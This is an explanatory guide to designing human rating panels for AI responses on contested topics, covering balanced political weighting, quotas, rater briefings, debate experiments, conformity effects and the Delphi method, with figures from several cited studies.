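In the gun control example, response A scores 0.80 in one camp and 0.40 in the other, while response B scores 0.65 in each. Both are on the frontier, and B wins because its gap is zero. A useless response that scored 0.30 in both camps would also have no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because B beats it in both camps.

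Maximum equal approval requires more than a balanced panel. Equal numbers stop the larger camp from winning by size, but a response can still win because nearly everyone in one camp approves of it. A response with 95% approval in one camp and 45% in the other averages 70% on a balanced panel and beats B, though most of the second camp doesn't approve of it.

Strict equality can also give odd results when there are few responses to choose from. Suppose two camps give one response scores of 0.90 and 0.60, and another 0.55 and 0.62. The formula picks the second because its gap is smaller, although one camp rates the first far higher and the other rates it only slightly lower. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores would pick the first. Stray and colleagues tried this rule and another based on the ratio of the scores, and both gave much the same results on their data. The aggregation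 section covers further rules for combining camps' ratings.

### What PARETO found

The researchers took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, ten per issue, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones on either side. They collected eight responses to each prompt, none longer than about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT also wrote the other three, an argument for each side and a balanced response that gave each side one short paragraph and closed with a sentence on the trade-offs. Half the balanced responses put the "for" side first.

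Each of 7,434 US participants rated one response on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it. They marked their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The approval scores below are averages on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), so 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of people approved. The last two columns give the share of the 20 issues on which each type of response was on the frontier, and the share on which it came closest to maximum equal approval.

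| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
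| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one type of response scored above 0.60 with both liberals and conservatives. On school vouchers and the protection of hate speech, the best scored about 0.70 with both. Four of the five default responses scored higher with liberals. Grok's average gap between the two camps was tiny, but both liked other responses more, so it was almost never on the frontier. The average also doesn't show how much Grok's lean varied by issue. For example, it leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation.

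These averages suggest that a panel would favour the conservative or the liberal argument over the balanced response only if about 78% or more of its members belonged to the matching camp. It would prefer GPT's default answer to the balanced one once about 73% of its members were liberal. A moderately unbalanced panel may therefore still choose a good compromise response if one is among the options. Leaving that response out could do more harm than a 60 to 40 split among the raters.

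On average, people's approval of the balanced response was less than 10% lower than their approval of an argument for their own side. On abortion it was 26% lower among conservatives, and on moving police funding to social services it was 14% lower among liberals. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote that there was "no place for school vouchers, period". When the statement was "This AI response is fair", the average drop was 2% or less. Some people evidently accept that an answer is fair without approving of it, so a developer should decide whether the panel is to judge fairness or approval.

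Differences by age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment were small and almost always indistinguishable from zero after controlling for the issue, the prompt, the type of response and the participant's side. This is the most direct evidence that balancing positions matters more than balancing demographics on contested political items. But it comes from one country and from issues chosen because people disagree about them. Only about 19 people rated each response, so the results are much more reliable for a type of response than for any single response.

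### Ratings of slant by party

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran a larger survey in 2025 that grouped people by party. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared anonymous responses in pairs and judged which way each leaned.

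*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies in the survey and Democrats in models from seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. A panel's partisan mix would therefore have had little effect on its verdict about the slant's direction, but would have changed its estimate of the slant's size. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less bias in the responses and rated their quality higher.

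Hall's essay covers a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to responses without a perceived slant. All three groups also tended to see a left-wing slant in Grok, which had the most left-leaning score of any model, whereas PARETO found almost no overall gap. The model may have changed between the studies. The questions also differed, since Westwood and his co-authors asked which way a response leaned and PARETO asked whether people approved of it. A refusal to answer, for example, might have no slant and still not get anyone's approval.

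### When camps should count equally

Giving both sides equal weight makes sense when a model will serve people on each side of a dispute over values and needs the trust of both. It also makes sense when the panel's majority is an accident of recruitment. If more liberals than conservatives sign up for online studies, the liberal majority on the panel is not evidence that the answer it prefers is better.

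Proportional weighting is better when the aim is to estimate what a population wants. If a fifth of users prefer long answers to cooking questions, a developer choosing between long and short answers has no reason to give that fifth half the votes. Proportional weighting is also safer when one camp is very small. If a camp that makes up 5% of the population gets half the weight, each of its members counts 19 times as much as a person on the other side.

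Stray and colleagues suggest deciding which positions qualify as a camp by how many people hold them. Under their rule, if an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population should have a place. This avoids judging the merit of each view, but it can exclude an old and well-argued position because too few people hold it.

Critics of formal equality argue that giving unequal sides equal weight preserves the imbalance of power between them. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, so equal weight gives it more influence than its numbers would. They add that openly favouring either side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people disagree about which side has the power. None of these replies helps a group that is both large and weak, and the researchers accept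 that unequal weights may sometimes be right.

### Balance and factual error

A stronger objection is that giving each camp equal weight can reward falsehood. Suppose one camp believes a false claim about vaccines. A response that plainly corrects the claim scores 0.90 with one camp and 0.30 with the other, while a vague response that presents it as an open question scores 0.55 with both. Under maximum equal approval, the vague response wins.

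PARETO mostly avoids this problem by its choice of issues. Its canonical questions are about policy, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. Stray and colleagues also expect the method to encourage accuracy, because each camp will mark down misleading arguments from the other. They present this as a hypothesis for future work, and it seems least likely to hold where a camp sincerely believes a false claim.

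Some evidence suggests that opposing camps can agree on corrections. On the social network X, users write Community Notes to add context to misleading posts, and the system favours notes that people with different political views find helpful. It infers each rater's leaning from past ratings, so it doesn't need to ask about politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares notes written by language models with notes written by people. Raters on the left, in the middle and on the right all rated the models' notes more favourably, with the largest difference in the middle. But helpfulness ratings don't measure accuracy, and a note that one camp refuses to believe may never reach the system's threshold for helpfulness.

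Hall agrees that perceived neutrality and truth can diverge. His example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Hall says in Harrison's article that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

A developer can deal with the clearest cases by checking facts first. Qualified reviewers remove responses that contain false statements, and the balanced panel then chooses among the rest. A vague response could still pass if it says nothing false, so the reviewers should also reject answers that treat a settled question as open. Cases are harder when the camps disagree about which sources to trust, which Stray and colleagues suspect is true of most disputes over facts. In those cases, choosing the reviewers raises the same problem of balance as choosing the panel.

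### Quotas and weights

A quota sets how many people a developer recruits from each group. PARETO used the recruitment platform Prolific, where members had already stated their political leanings. Because pilot studies had attracted too many liberals, the researchers set quotas of 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. The liberal and moderate quotas filled within a few days at $2.25 per person. The researchers then reopened the survey to conservatives only and raised the payment to $3.00.

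Weighting corrects the balance after people have given their ratings. On a panel of 70 people from one camp and 30 from the other, each of the 70 gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each of the 30 gets 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, so that each camp counts for half. Weighting makes the result less precise because it depends heavily on a few people. If ratings vary equally within both camps, these 100 raters give as precise a result as 84 raters split equally between the camps. With a split of 90 to 10, the result is only as precise as one from 36 equally split raters. Weighting can't represent a camp that has no members on the panel.

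PARETO combined the two methods. It set quotas by general ideology, which the platform already had on record, and then averaged approval separately for each side of each issue. The quotas ensured that both sides had enough people, and the separate averages removed any remaining imbalance. This is a sensible default for a developer who covers many issues with one pool of raters.

A developer can also collect more ratings from the groups whose views are hardest to predict. Mehrotra and her co-authors had a language model estimate how different age groups would rate a text, then collected more human ratings from the groups for which the model was likely to be wrong. They weighted each human rating by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the extra ratings didn't distort the estimates. For judgements of politeness, the method raised the average number of ratings by people aged 50 and over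 from 9.2 to 12.2 and reduced the error in that group's estimate from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, compared with spreading the ratings at random.

However, the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1 points for politeness and from 3.9 to 6.0 points for offensiveness. Extra ratings for one group leave less of the budget for the others.

### Opt-in panels

A panel can fill its quotas and still be unrepresentative. Members of an opt-in panel have signed up for paid online studies and may differ from other people in ways the quotas don't cover. PARETO's participants closely matched the racial make-up of the United States and met political quotas, but most were women, and half were between 29 and 49 years old.

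Visible differences such as sex and age may not matter much, since they had little effect on approval in PARETO. Less visible differences are harder to dismiss. For example, conservatives who join an online research platform may be more comfortable with technology than conservatives who don't. If 60% of the panel's conservatives approve of a response but only 50% of conservatives in general would, a panel with two equal camps would overstate overall approval by five percentage points. Recruiting more conservatives from the same platform would reduce random error but not this bias.

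Higher pay can attract people who wouldn't otherwise take part, though perhaps only those already on the platform. Recruiting some raters from a random sample of addresses or phone numbers would reach people outside it but cost more. Developers can at least look for signs that a panel is unrepresentative by asking it a few questions from a high-quality national survey, including some on the use and trust of AI, and comparing each camp's answers with those of the same camp in the survey. PARETO's canonical questions work well for this because most of them closely follow the wording of established polls. A large mismatch would be a reason to recruit elsewhere, though a match wouldn't prove that the panel judges responses as the public would.

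## Briefing raters with balanced materials

A panel with equal numbers from each side can still judge badly if its members misunderstand the task, don't know the facts or have heard only one side of the argument. A briefing can help with all three problems, but each needs different material.

Suppose raters are comparing two responses to a user who asked whether rent control helps tenants. The instructions in their briefing materials explain what to judge, such as whether a response covers the dispute fairly rather than whether they agree with it. The evidence covers what researchers have found, such as how rents and building changed in cities that introduced rent control. The arguments show how each side interprets the evidence and why the issue matters to them. Supporters may stress that tenants can stay in their homes, and opponents that landlords have less reason to build.

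| Material | Error it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on the criterion | Raters answer different questions, or misread the one they have | Ignorance of the facts |
| Evidence on the facts | Raters accept a false claim or reject a true one | Disagreement over values |
| Arguments from opposing sides | Raters mark down a point because they have never heard anyone make it well | Different priorities among people who know both cases |

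Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, use a simple model of where errors come from:

judgement = truth + group offset + rater noise

The group offset is how far the average judgement of a group, such as conservative raters, lies from the correct one. It can come from limited expertise or from ideology. Clear instructions should mainly reduce the noise, while evidence should reduce the part of the offset that comes from limited expertise. Opposing arguments are meant to reduce the part that comes from ideology. On a question of values, though, there may be no correct judgement, and a gap between groups that remains after a good briefing may be a real difference of view.

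The same study gives a good example of a clear criterion. Its raters scored how misleading news articles were, and a separate question asked how much harm it would do if people were misinformed about the topic. The researchers worried that without the second question, some raters, but not others, would go easy on misleading articles about trivial topics. A developer could likewise ask raters both how fair a response is and how far they agree with it, so that they can record their agreement separately.

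### How deliberative polls prepare a briefing

South Korea's Shin-Kori poll shows one way to divide the writing of briefing materials. In 2017 a state commission asked a panel of citizens whether the country should finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, a catalogue of public participation projects, panel members received a 70-page sourcebook by post about two weeks before the final three-day session. The commission wrote a chapter on how the poll worked and another on the science of nuclear power and its history in Korea. Major stakeholders on each side wrote a chapter making their case.

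When advocates write the chapter for their own side, each side can argue as strongly as it likes, and neither can complain that a neutral author weakened its case. But one side's chapter may contain errors or be better written than the other's. Outside reviewers, who usually vet the materials in deliberative polls, can catch some of these problems.

Raters who earn their money per task won't read 70 pages. A page or two per issue is more realistic, and a developer could prepare it as follows:

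1. **Draft both cases.** Someone who holds each position writes its case, within the same word limit. A neutral editor writes the facts that both sides share and checks the claims in each case.
2. **Ask each camp to rate the draft.** Reviewers from both camps, who won't serve on the panel, say whether the draft puts their own side's case fairly.
3. **Revise.** Suppose 82% of one camp say yes but only 55% of the other. The developer asks the dissatisfied reviewers what is missing or wrong, rewrites the text and tries it on new reviewers.
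4. **Vary the order.** Half of each camp reads one side's case first, and the other half reads the other side's first.
5. **Record the version.** The developer stores the version and the order with every rating. Otherwise, if the text changes halfway through a project, a shift in the ratings may look like a change in the model.

The revisions can aim for maximum equal approval, the same goal as for a neutral response. With 40 reviewers per camp, the margin of error on an approval rate of 80% is about 12 percentage points, so a small gap between the camps could be due to chance. Some reviewers may object to any mention of the other side, as some of PARETO's participants did, and redrafting won't satisfy them.

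The evidence so far is discouraging for testing drafts on language models that play members of each camp, though it would be cheaper. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) built simulated panellists from the survey records of real people in the Shin-Kori poll and gave them short summaries of both sides' arguments. Support for finishing the reactors fell in five of six models, by up to 28 percentage points, whereas it rose by about 2 points in the real panel at the same stage. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) ran a similar test with data from America in One Room, a US deliberative poll held in 2019. The real participants became slightly less hostile to the opposing party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Simulated participants run on GPT-5.1 became more hostile after a balanced briefing, by 0.50 points, while those run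 on three other models became less hostile by five to seven times as much as the real participants. The real participants had also talked to one another, so the comparison isn't exact, but models that react so differently from people are a poor guide to whether people will find a briefing fair.

### Evidence: rating misleading news articles

Resnick and his co-authors tested how evidence affects ordinary people's ratings of 368 news articles. They recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the first, people opened an article and rated how misleading it was, from 1 to 7. In the second, they had to search for evidence before rating and submit the best link they found. In the third, they reviewed up to four links from the searchers instead of searching. These were the most popular link among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives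 and overall. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article. Four journalists also rated the articles and had to search for evidence.

| | No research | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Same, political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Same, non-political articles | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
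| Raters needed to equal one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to equal three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

A group of raters matches one journalist when the group's average rating predicts another journalist's rating as well as a single journalist's rating does. The political and non-political rows cover the larger of two collections, which contains articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for fact-checking. The smaller collection contains popular stories from mainstream and low-quality sites. For those stories, evidence hardly changed the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings (0.83, 0.83 and 0.85).

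Evidence brought the two camps closer on political articles, where they had been furthest apart. The links chosen from across the political spectrum, the study's closest equivalent to balanced materials, produced the most agreement overall. But when researchers averaged five or more ratings, those from people who had searched for themselves matched the journalists' ratings better. Resnick and colleagues think that raters who all looked at the same few links may have made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. They suspect the best procedure is for raters to search for themselves and also look at links that people with different politics have found.

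Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualifying stage, compared with 41% of those who did no research, so the searchers who remained may have matched the journalists better partly because they were more conscientious. That doesn't explain the results for shared links, where 39% passed. The searchers also followed the same procedure as the journalists, which may have brought their ratings closer together. Conservatives matched the journalists less well than liberals did in every condition. This could reflect bias among conservatives, bias that liberals and journalists share, or a difference in expertise, and the study can't show which.

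The task is more like checking a model's factual response than comparing two accurate responses that emphasise different things, where a web search might not help much.

### Evidence: two AI debaters or one adviser

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested opposing arguments on people who already held firm views. The study recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

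Participants gave a first answer, then either followed a debate or heard from a single adviser. In the debates, two copies of the model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. The adviser was one copy arguing for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Participants could question the models between rounds before answering again. A debate is therefore like a two-sided briefing, and the adviser is like a one-sided briefing that may be wrong.

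| Correct answers, before and after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both groups became about seven points more accurate after the debates. Mainstream participants' final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with the single adviser. For sceptics the difference was under five points, which could be chance (the paper's text gives p = 0.2, although a chart caption gives p < 0.01). The debates didn't bring the groups closer in accuracy, since they were only two points apart to begin with, but the single adviser left them eight points apart. The study is therefore better evidence that balanced arguments improve accuracy than that they reduce polarisation.

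*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger study. The 507 participants, split across five conditions, judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant saw only one exchange. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words, so the whole exchange was about as long as a practical briefing for raters. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from one side lowered it slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate readers started ten points lower, which gave them more room to improve, and their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

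In both studies, one of the two sides was right, so judgements could be scored for accuracy. That isn't possible for questions like the ethics of abortion, where these results show only that a two-sided briefing may help raters with the facts involved.

Time is another limit. A session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes. If each rating took that long, the 300-person panel described earlier would need 2,200 hours for its 12,000 ratings instead of 1,000 hours. Briefing raters once per issue takes much less time, because ten minutes of reading spread over 20 items on the same issue adds half a minute to each.

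### Separating information from talk

Deliberative polls combine reading with discussion, so a before-and-after survey can't show which of them changed people's minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues built an experiment into a poll to find out (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, 2010). In 2002, 133 residents of the area around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend considering how many commercial flights the local airport should have and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses.

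The organisers sent participants balanced materials on both issues in advance. On the Saturday morning, half the small groups discussed the airport and half discussed revenue sharing, and then everyone completed a survey before switching topics. When they took the survey, all of them had received the materials on revenue sharing, but only half had discussed it. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* that the views of those who had discussed revenue sharing shifted dramatically, while the others' views didn't shift at all.

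Discussing the airport had only a slight effect. Participants had probably heard most of the arguments before, since the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year. It had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

The result for revenue sharing doesn't establish that a briefing has no effect on its own. The experiment compares a booklet with a whole morning's programme, so it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Participants also questioned a panel of experts and advocates that morning, which gave them more information. Some may have barely looked at the booklet at home.

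The Shin-Kori panel's results were different. Jang and her co-authors report them by stage, counting only members who had chosen a side. Support for finishing the reactors was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after members had received study materials and presentations, and 59.2% after the three-day session. Jung (2017) reported in *The Korea Times* that the 471 members' final vote was 59.5% to 40.5% in favour.

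So the balance between the sides shifted slightly when members received the information, and the three-day session added nothing to that shift. However, these percentages leave out undecided members, most of whom eventually supported finishing the reactors. Any switches in opposite directions would also cancel out in the totals. The organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so outsiders can't trace who moved at which stage. The figures also lack a control group, so news during those weeks might account for a shift of two points.

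Carro and colleagues separated the stages more cleanly in one of their conditions. People answered alone, read a debate and answered again, then talked in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes and answered a third time. Their accuracy was 52.0% at first, 63.0% after reading and 62.2% after talking. The gain from reading was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but accuracy did not rise any further after the discussion.

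These results may reflect differences between the tasks. In New Haven, participants were forming opinions on an unfamiliar policy and could question experts. Carro's participants were choosing between two factual statements and could consult only other non-experts. Most rating work is closer to Carro's task. For a developer whose items depend on facts, a written briefing is the cheaper measure and probably provides most of the benefit. Raters judging an unfamiliar policy question may also need a chance to ask questions.

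### How a briefing can mislead

Presenting two sides of a settled question can lead people to abandon a correct answer. In Rahman's study, mainstream participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and from a wrong answer to a correct one in about 15.5%, so the debates did more good than harm. But hearing an adviser argue for the right answer worked better. Among mainstream participants who started with the wrong answer, 78% switched to the right one after hearing the adviser, compared with about 43% after a debate. When a developer already knows the answer, the briefing should present it as evidence, with its source, and keep the two-sided format for questions still in dispute.

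A developer can detect false balance by having raters judge test items with verified answers before and after the briefing, then counting how many correct judgements become wrong. Another sign is that raters' scores on these items move towards the middle of the scale.

**Order effects.** People may anchor on the first argument they read and judge the second against it. The last argument can also have an advantage. Carro and her co-authors had both debaters write each round at the same time, because earlier research had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. They also produced each debate in both orders. Varying the order keeps these effects from favouring one side across the panel, though individual raters may still lean one way.

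A developer can measure the effect of reading order by having one group of raters read the case for gun control first and another group read it second. Suppose 62% of the first group approve of a response, compared with 54% of the second. With 100 raters in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the 8-point gap could easily be chance. About 300 raters in each group would bring the margin down to 8 points.

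Raters may treat the briefing as a list of correct points and reward responses that repeat it. They would then mark down a response that makes a sound argument missing from the briefing. Raters might also infer from a two-sided briefing that every good response presents both sides, even when the user asked for help with a persuasive essay.

Agreement between raters would rise in this case, making the panel look better than it is. Shared links had a similar effect in Resnick's study, producing the highest agreement but not the best match with journalists. A direct test is to write two equally fair versions of the briefing that use different arguments, and give each to half the panel. If raters prefer responses that use the arguments from their own version, they are scoring how well responses match the briefing. It also helps to keep the briefing to the issue itself and to show any analysis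 of the responses only after raters have committed to a judgement.

**Briefing can make raters better informed than the people the model will serve.** After reading a page on rent control, a rater may find a basic explanation tedious and prefer a response that goes straight to the finer points, while a user new to the subject may need the basics. Briefing can also change who stays on the panel, as it may have done in Resnick's study, where the harder task drove more people away.

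Deliberative polls create this gap on purpose. Informed opinion is the right standard for deciding what rule a model should follow on a contested subject, or whether a response is accurate, but the wrong one for deciding whether an explanation is clear to a beginner. A developer who needs both kinds of judgement can leave a random part of the panel without a briefing and compare its ratings with the rest. If the two groups prefer different responses, the unbriefed raters are the better guide to what users will find clear, while the briefed raters are the better guide to whether a response omits something important.

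## Taking judgements in confidence

After the briefing, raters give their first judgements, and the developer has to decide who can see them and when. Calling a rating "anonymous" can mean any of four things: the rater gave it before hearing what anyone else thinks, the other panel members never see it, the developer does not know who gave it, or the rater does not know which model wrote the response.

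A panel can have any of these protections without the others. If everyone votes at once by a show of hands, raters decide independently, but everyone can see how they voted. A secret ballot after a long discussion hides the votes, but by then the raters have influenced each other.

| Protection | Bias it addresses | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before hearing others | Copying, including honest deference to someone who seems to know more | A mistake or preference that raters share from the start |
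| Hiding ratings from other panel members | Going along with the group to avoid disapproval | Believing a group that is wrong |
| Hiding names from the developer | Giving the verdict the developer seems to want | Pressure from other raters |
| Hiding which model wrote the response | Favouring or punishing a model for its maker's reputation | Preferences for length, layout or tone |

### What copying does to a majority vote

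Copying can wipe out the gain from a majority vote. In the earlier example, voting raised accuracy from 70% for one rater to 84% for five independent raters. If two of the five copy the first rater, those three votes form a majority, and the panel is right exactly as often as the first rater. If only one copies, the panel is right 78% of the time, the same as three independent raters.

Copying also makes a panel look more reliable. Two independent raters who are each 70% accurate agree on 58% of items, while a rater and her copiers agree on all of them. A developer who chose the panel with more agreement would pick the less accurate one.

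### Why a secret vote may not be enough

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each person answered in a group whose other members were working for him, and on most trials those members all gave the same wrong answer. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people went along with the wrong answer 29% of the time.

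People might conform to a group for two reasons. Under normative influence, a person goes along with the group to avoid disapproval. Under informational influence, she takes the group's answer as evidence and starts to doubt her own. Answering in secret should remove normative influence but not informational influence, because she has still heard what everyone else said. Deliberative polls and some crowdworker discussions end with a secret vote to protect people from normative influence.

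Bond and Smith expected less conformity in the 14 experiments where the group never learned the participant's answer, but they found no significant difference. Bond's *Group Size and Conformity* (2005) covered 125 experiments, 15 of them private, and again found broadly similar conformity in public and private. It reused most of the earlier experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The private experiments were few and may have differed from the public ones in other ways, so neither analysis shows that secrecy is useless. Bond also cites a 1985 experiment on judging colours, in which a larger majority had more effect on public answers than on private ones. But the two analyses do suggest that people who have already heard the group can repeat its mistake in a secret vote. Both left out experiments in which participants wrote down their own answer before hearing the others, so they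 can't show how well writing it down first protects against the group's influence.

Judging lines also differs from judging responses about gun control because the right line is usually obvious and disagreements about it don't end friendships. In the American experiments, people conformed more when the wrong line was close in length to the right one, so informational influence may be stronger when two responses are nearly equal in quality. On a contested political item, fear of disapproval may affect raters more than it affected Asch's participants, which would make secrecy more valuable.

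All these experiments set one person against a unanimous group. Bond notes that conformity can almost disappear when the majority isn't unanimous. A balanced panel should therefore offer some protection of its own, because a rater who disagrees with one half will probably have allies in the other.

### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested informational influence among people who answered in secret. They split 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students typed five estimates for each question. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy and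 gained nothing by agreeing.

When the students could see other people's estimates, their own still converged sharply, but the group's collective answer didn't become significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident.

An identity that the researchers use helps to explain this:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Individual error is the squared distance between one person's estimate and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and the group's average.

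Suppose four raters estimate how many errors a long report contains, and the true number is 10. They say 4, 8, 12 and 20, which average 11. The average squared error of the individual estimates is 36, their diversity (the average squared distance from the panel's average) is 35, and the squared error of the panel's average is 1. Each rater then sees the average and moves halfway towards it, so the estimates become 7.5, 9.5, 11.5 and 15.5. The average individual error falls to 9.75 and the diversity to 8.75. Every rater is now closer to the truth and to the other raters, but the panel's average is still 11, so its squared error is still 1.

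When raters' estimates converge, the truth can also end up near the edge of their range. A developer who treats the spread of ratings as a margin of error would then look for the answer in the wrong place.

The size of these effects may not carry over to ratings, because extreme scores can't distort an average as much on a scale from 1 to 5. A few wild guesses distorted the averages that the students saw. For example, there were 198 murders, and the average first guess was 838, although an average less sensitive to extreme guesses was 174.

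Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that social influence can improve a group's estimates. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calorie content of food, and randomly assigned them to a decentralised network (where influence is spread evenly), a centralised network (where a few people have most of it) or a control group. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, the group's estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones.

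Influence helps when people who are far from the truth move more than those who are close to it. In the example of the long report, suppose the raters who said 8 and 12 trust their estimates and don't move, while the other two move halfway to the average. The new average is 10.75, slightly better than 11. If everyone instead moves halfway towards a prominent colleague who said 20, the average becomes 15.5.

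The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the collective error in Zurich also fell slightly, especially when students saw only the average. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* attributes the mixed results in this field to how centralised the influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. A developer can control the centralisation but rarely knows the distribution in advance. A senior rater who speaks first, or a comment thread with one early and confident post, centralises influence on a panel. If raters are to see one another's judgements at all, it is safer to record the first round and then show them everyone's at once.

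### The Delphi method

The Delphi method tries to let people learn from one another without group pressure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s for expert forecasts. The members of a Delphi panel don't meet, and all exchanges go through a facilitator. A version for raters could work like this:

1. **First round.** Each rater scores a response from 1 to 5 and writes a short reason, without seeing anyone else's score.
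2. **Feedback.** The facilitator removes the names and sends everyone the median score, the range that contains the middle half of the scores, and the reasons.
3. **Second round.** Each rater keeps or changes her score. Anyone outside the middle range explains why.
4. **Further rounds.** The facilitator sends out a new summary with those explanations, and the raters score again. The process stops when scores barely change, and the final median is the panel's answer.

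The Delphi method hides raters' identities from one another, but their judgements are no longer independent after the first round. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory test of a version of Delphi in which participants were highly anonymous and saw little information about one another. They still influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions. The group's final accuracy depended heavily on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had been willing to say they were undecided.

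A response that states a falsehood fluently is tricky in this sense. Suppose four raters miss the false claim and score the response 4 or 5, while the fifth notices it and gives a 2. The fifth rater sees from the summary that she is the outlier. Her written reason is the panel's best chance of correcting the others, so the facilitator could send out the reasons first and the scores later, or withhold the scores entirely. The Zurich students who saw only an average took part in something close to a Delphi without reasons, and their groups gained little from it.

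The role of undecided participants also matters when choosing a rating scale. NVIDIA's scale has no zero, so its raters have to lean one way even when they can't choose. A panel that plans a second round should let raters record that they are unsure in the first round.

Three rounds can take raters up to three times as long as one, and they also take up the facilitator's time. The method would take too long for most training data, but it may be practical for a small set of test items or for worked examples in the guidelines.

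### PrivacyAlign: commit first, revise afterwards

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a commit-first step into the rating of AI outputs. Their 599 raters compared messages that AI agents had drafted for a user, looking for private details that the recipient didn't need. In one item, an aid worker asks for an email to a logistics officer listing the households that need extra rations. One draft gives names, family sizes and registration numbers, and the other adds the children's medical measurements.

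Each rater first marked whether either draft leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, chose the better draft, and explained the choice in at least 12 words. After she submitted these answers, the software revealed a comparison written by a language model, which listed the information in each draft and what appeared in only one of them. She could then revise any of her answers before saving them.

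This order lets a rater catch a detail she overlooked without the comparison shaping her first impression. The researchers told the model not to judge what was private or relevant, but a list of differences can still steer people. In one of their examples, the comparison includes the fact that one draft copies in a school nurse whom the user hadn't asked to include, and the rater cites the same detail as a leak in her annotation. She may well have noticed it herself, but only a record of her first answer could show whether she did.

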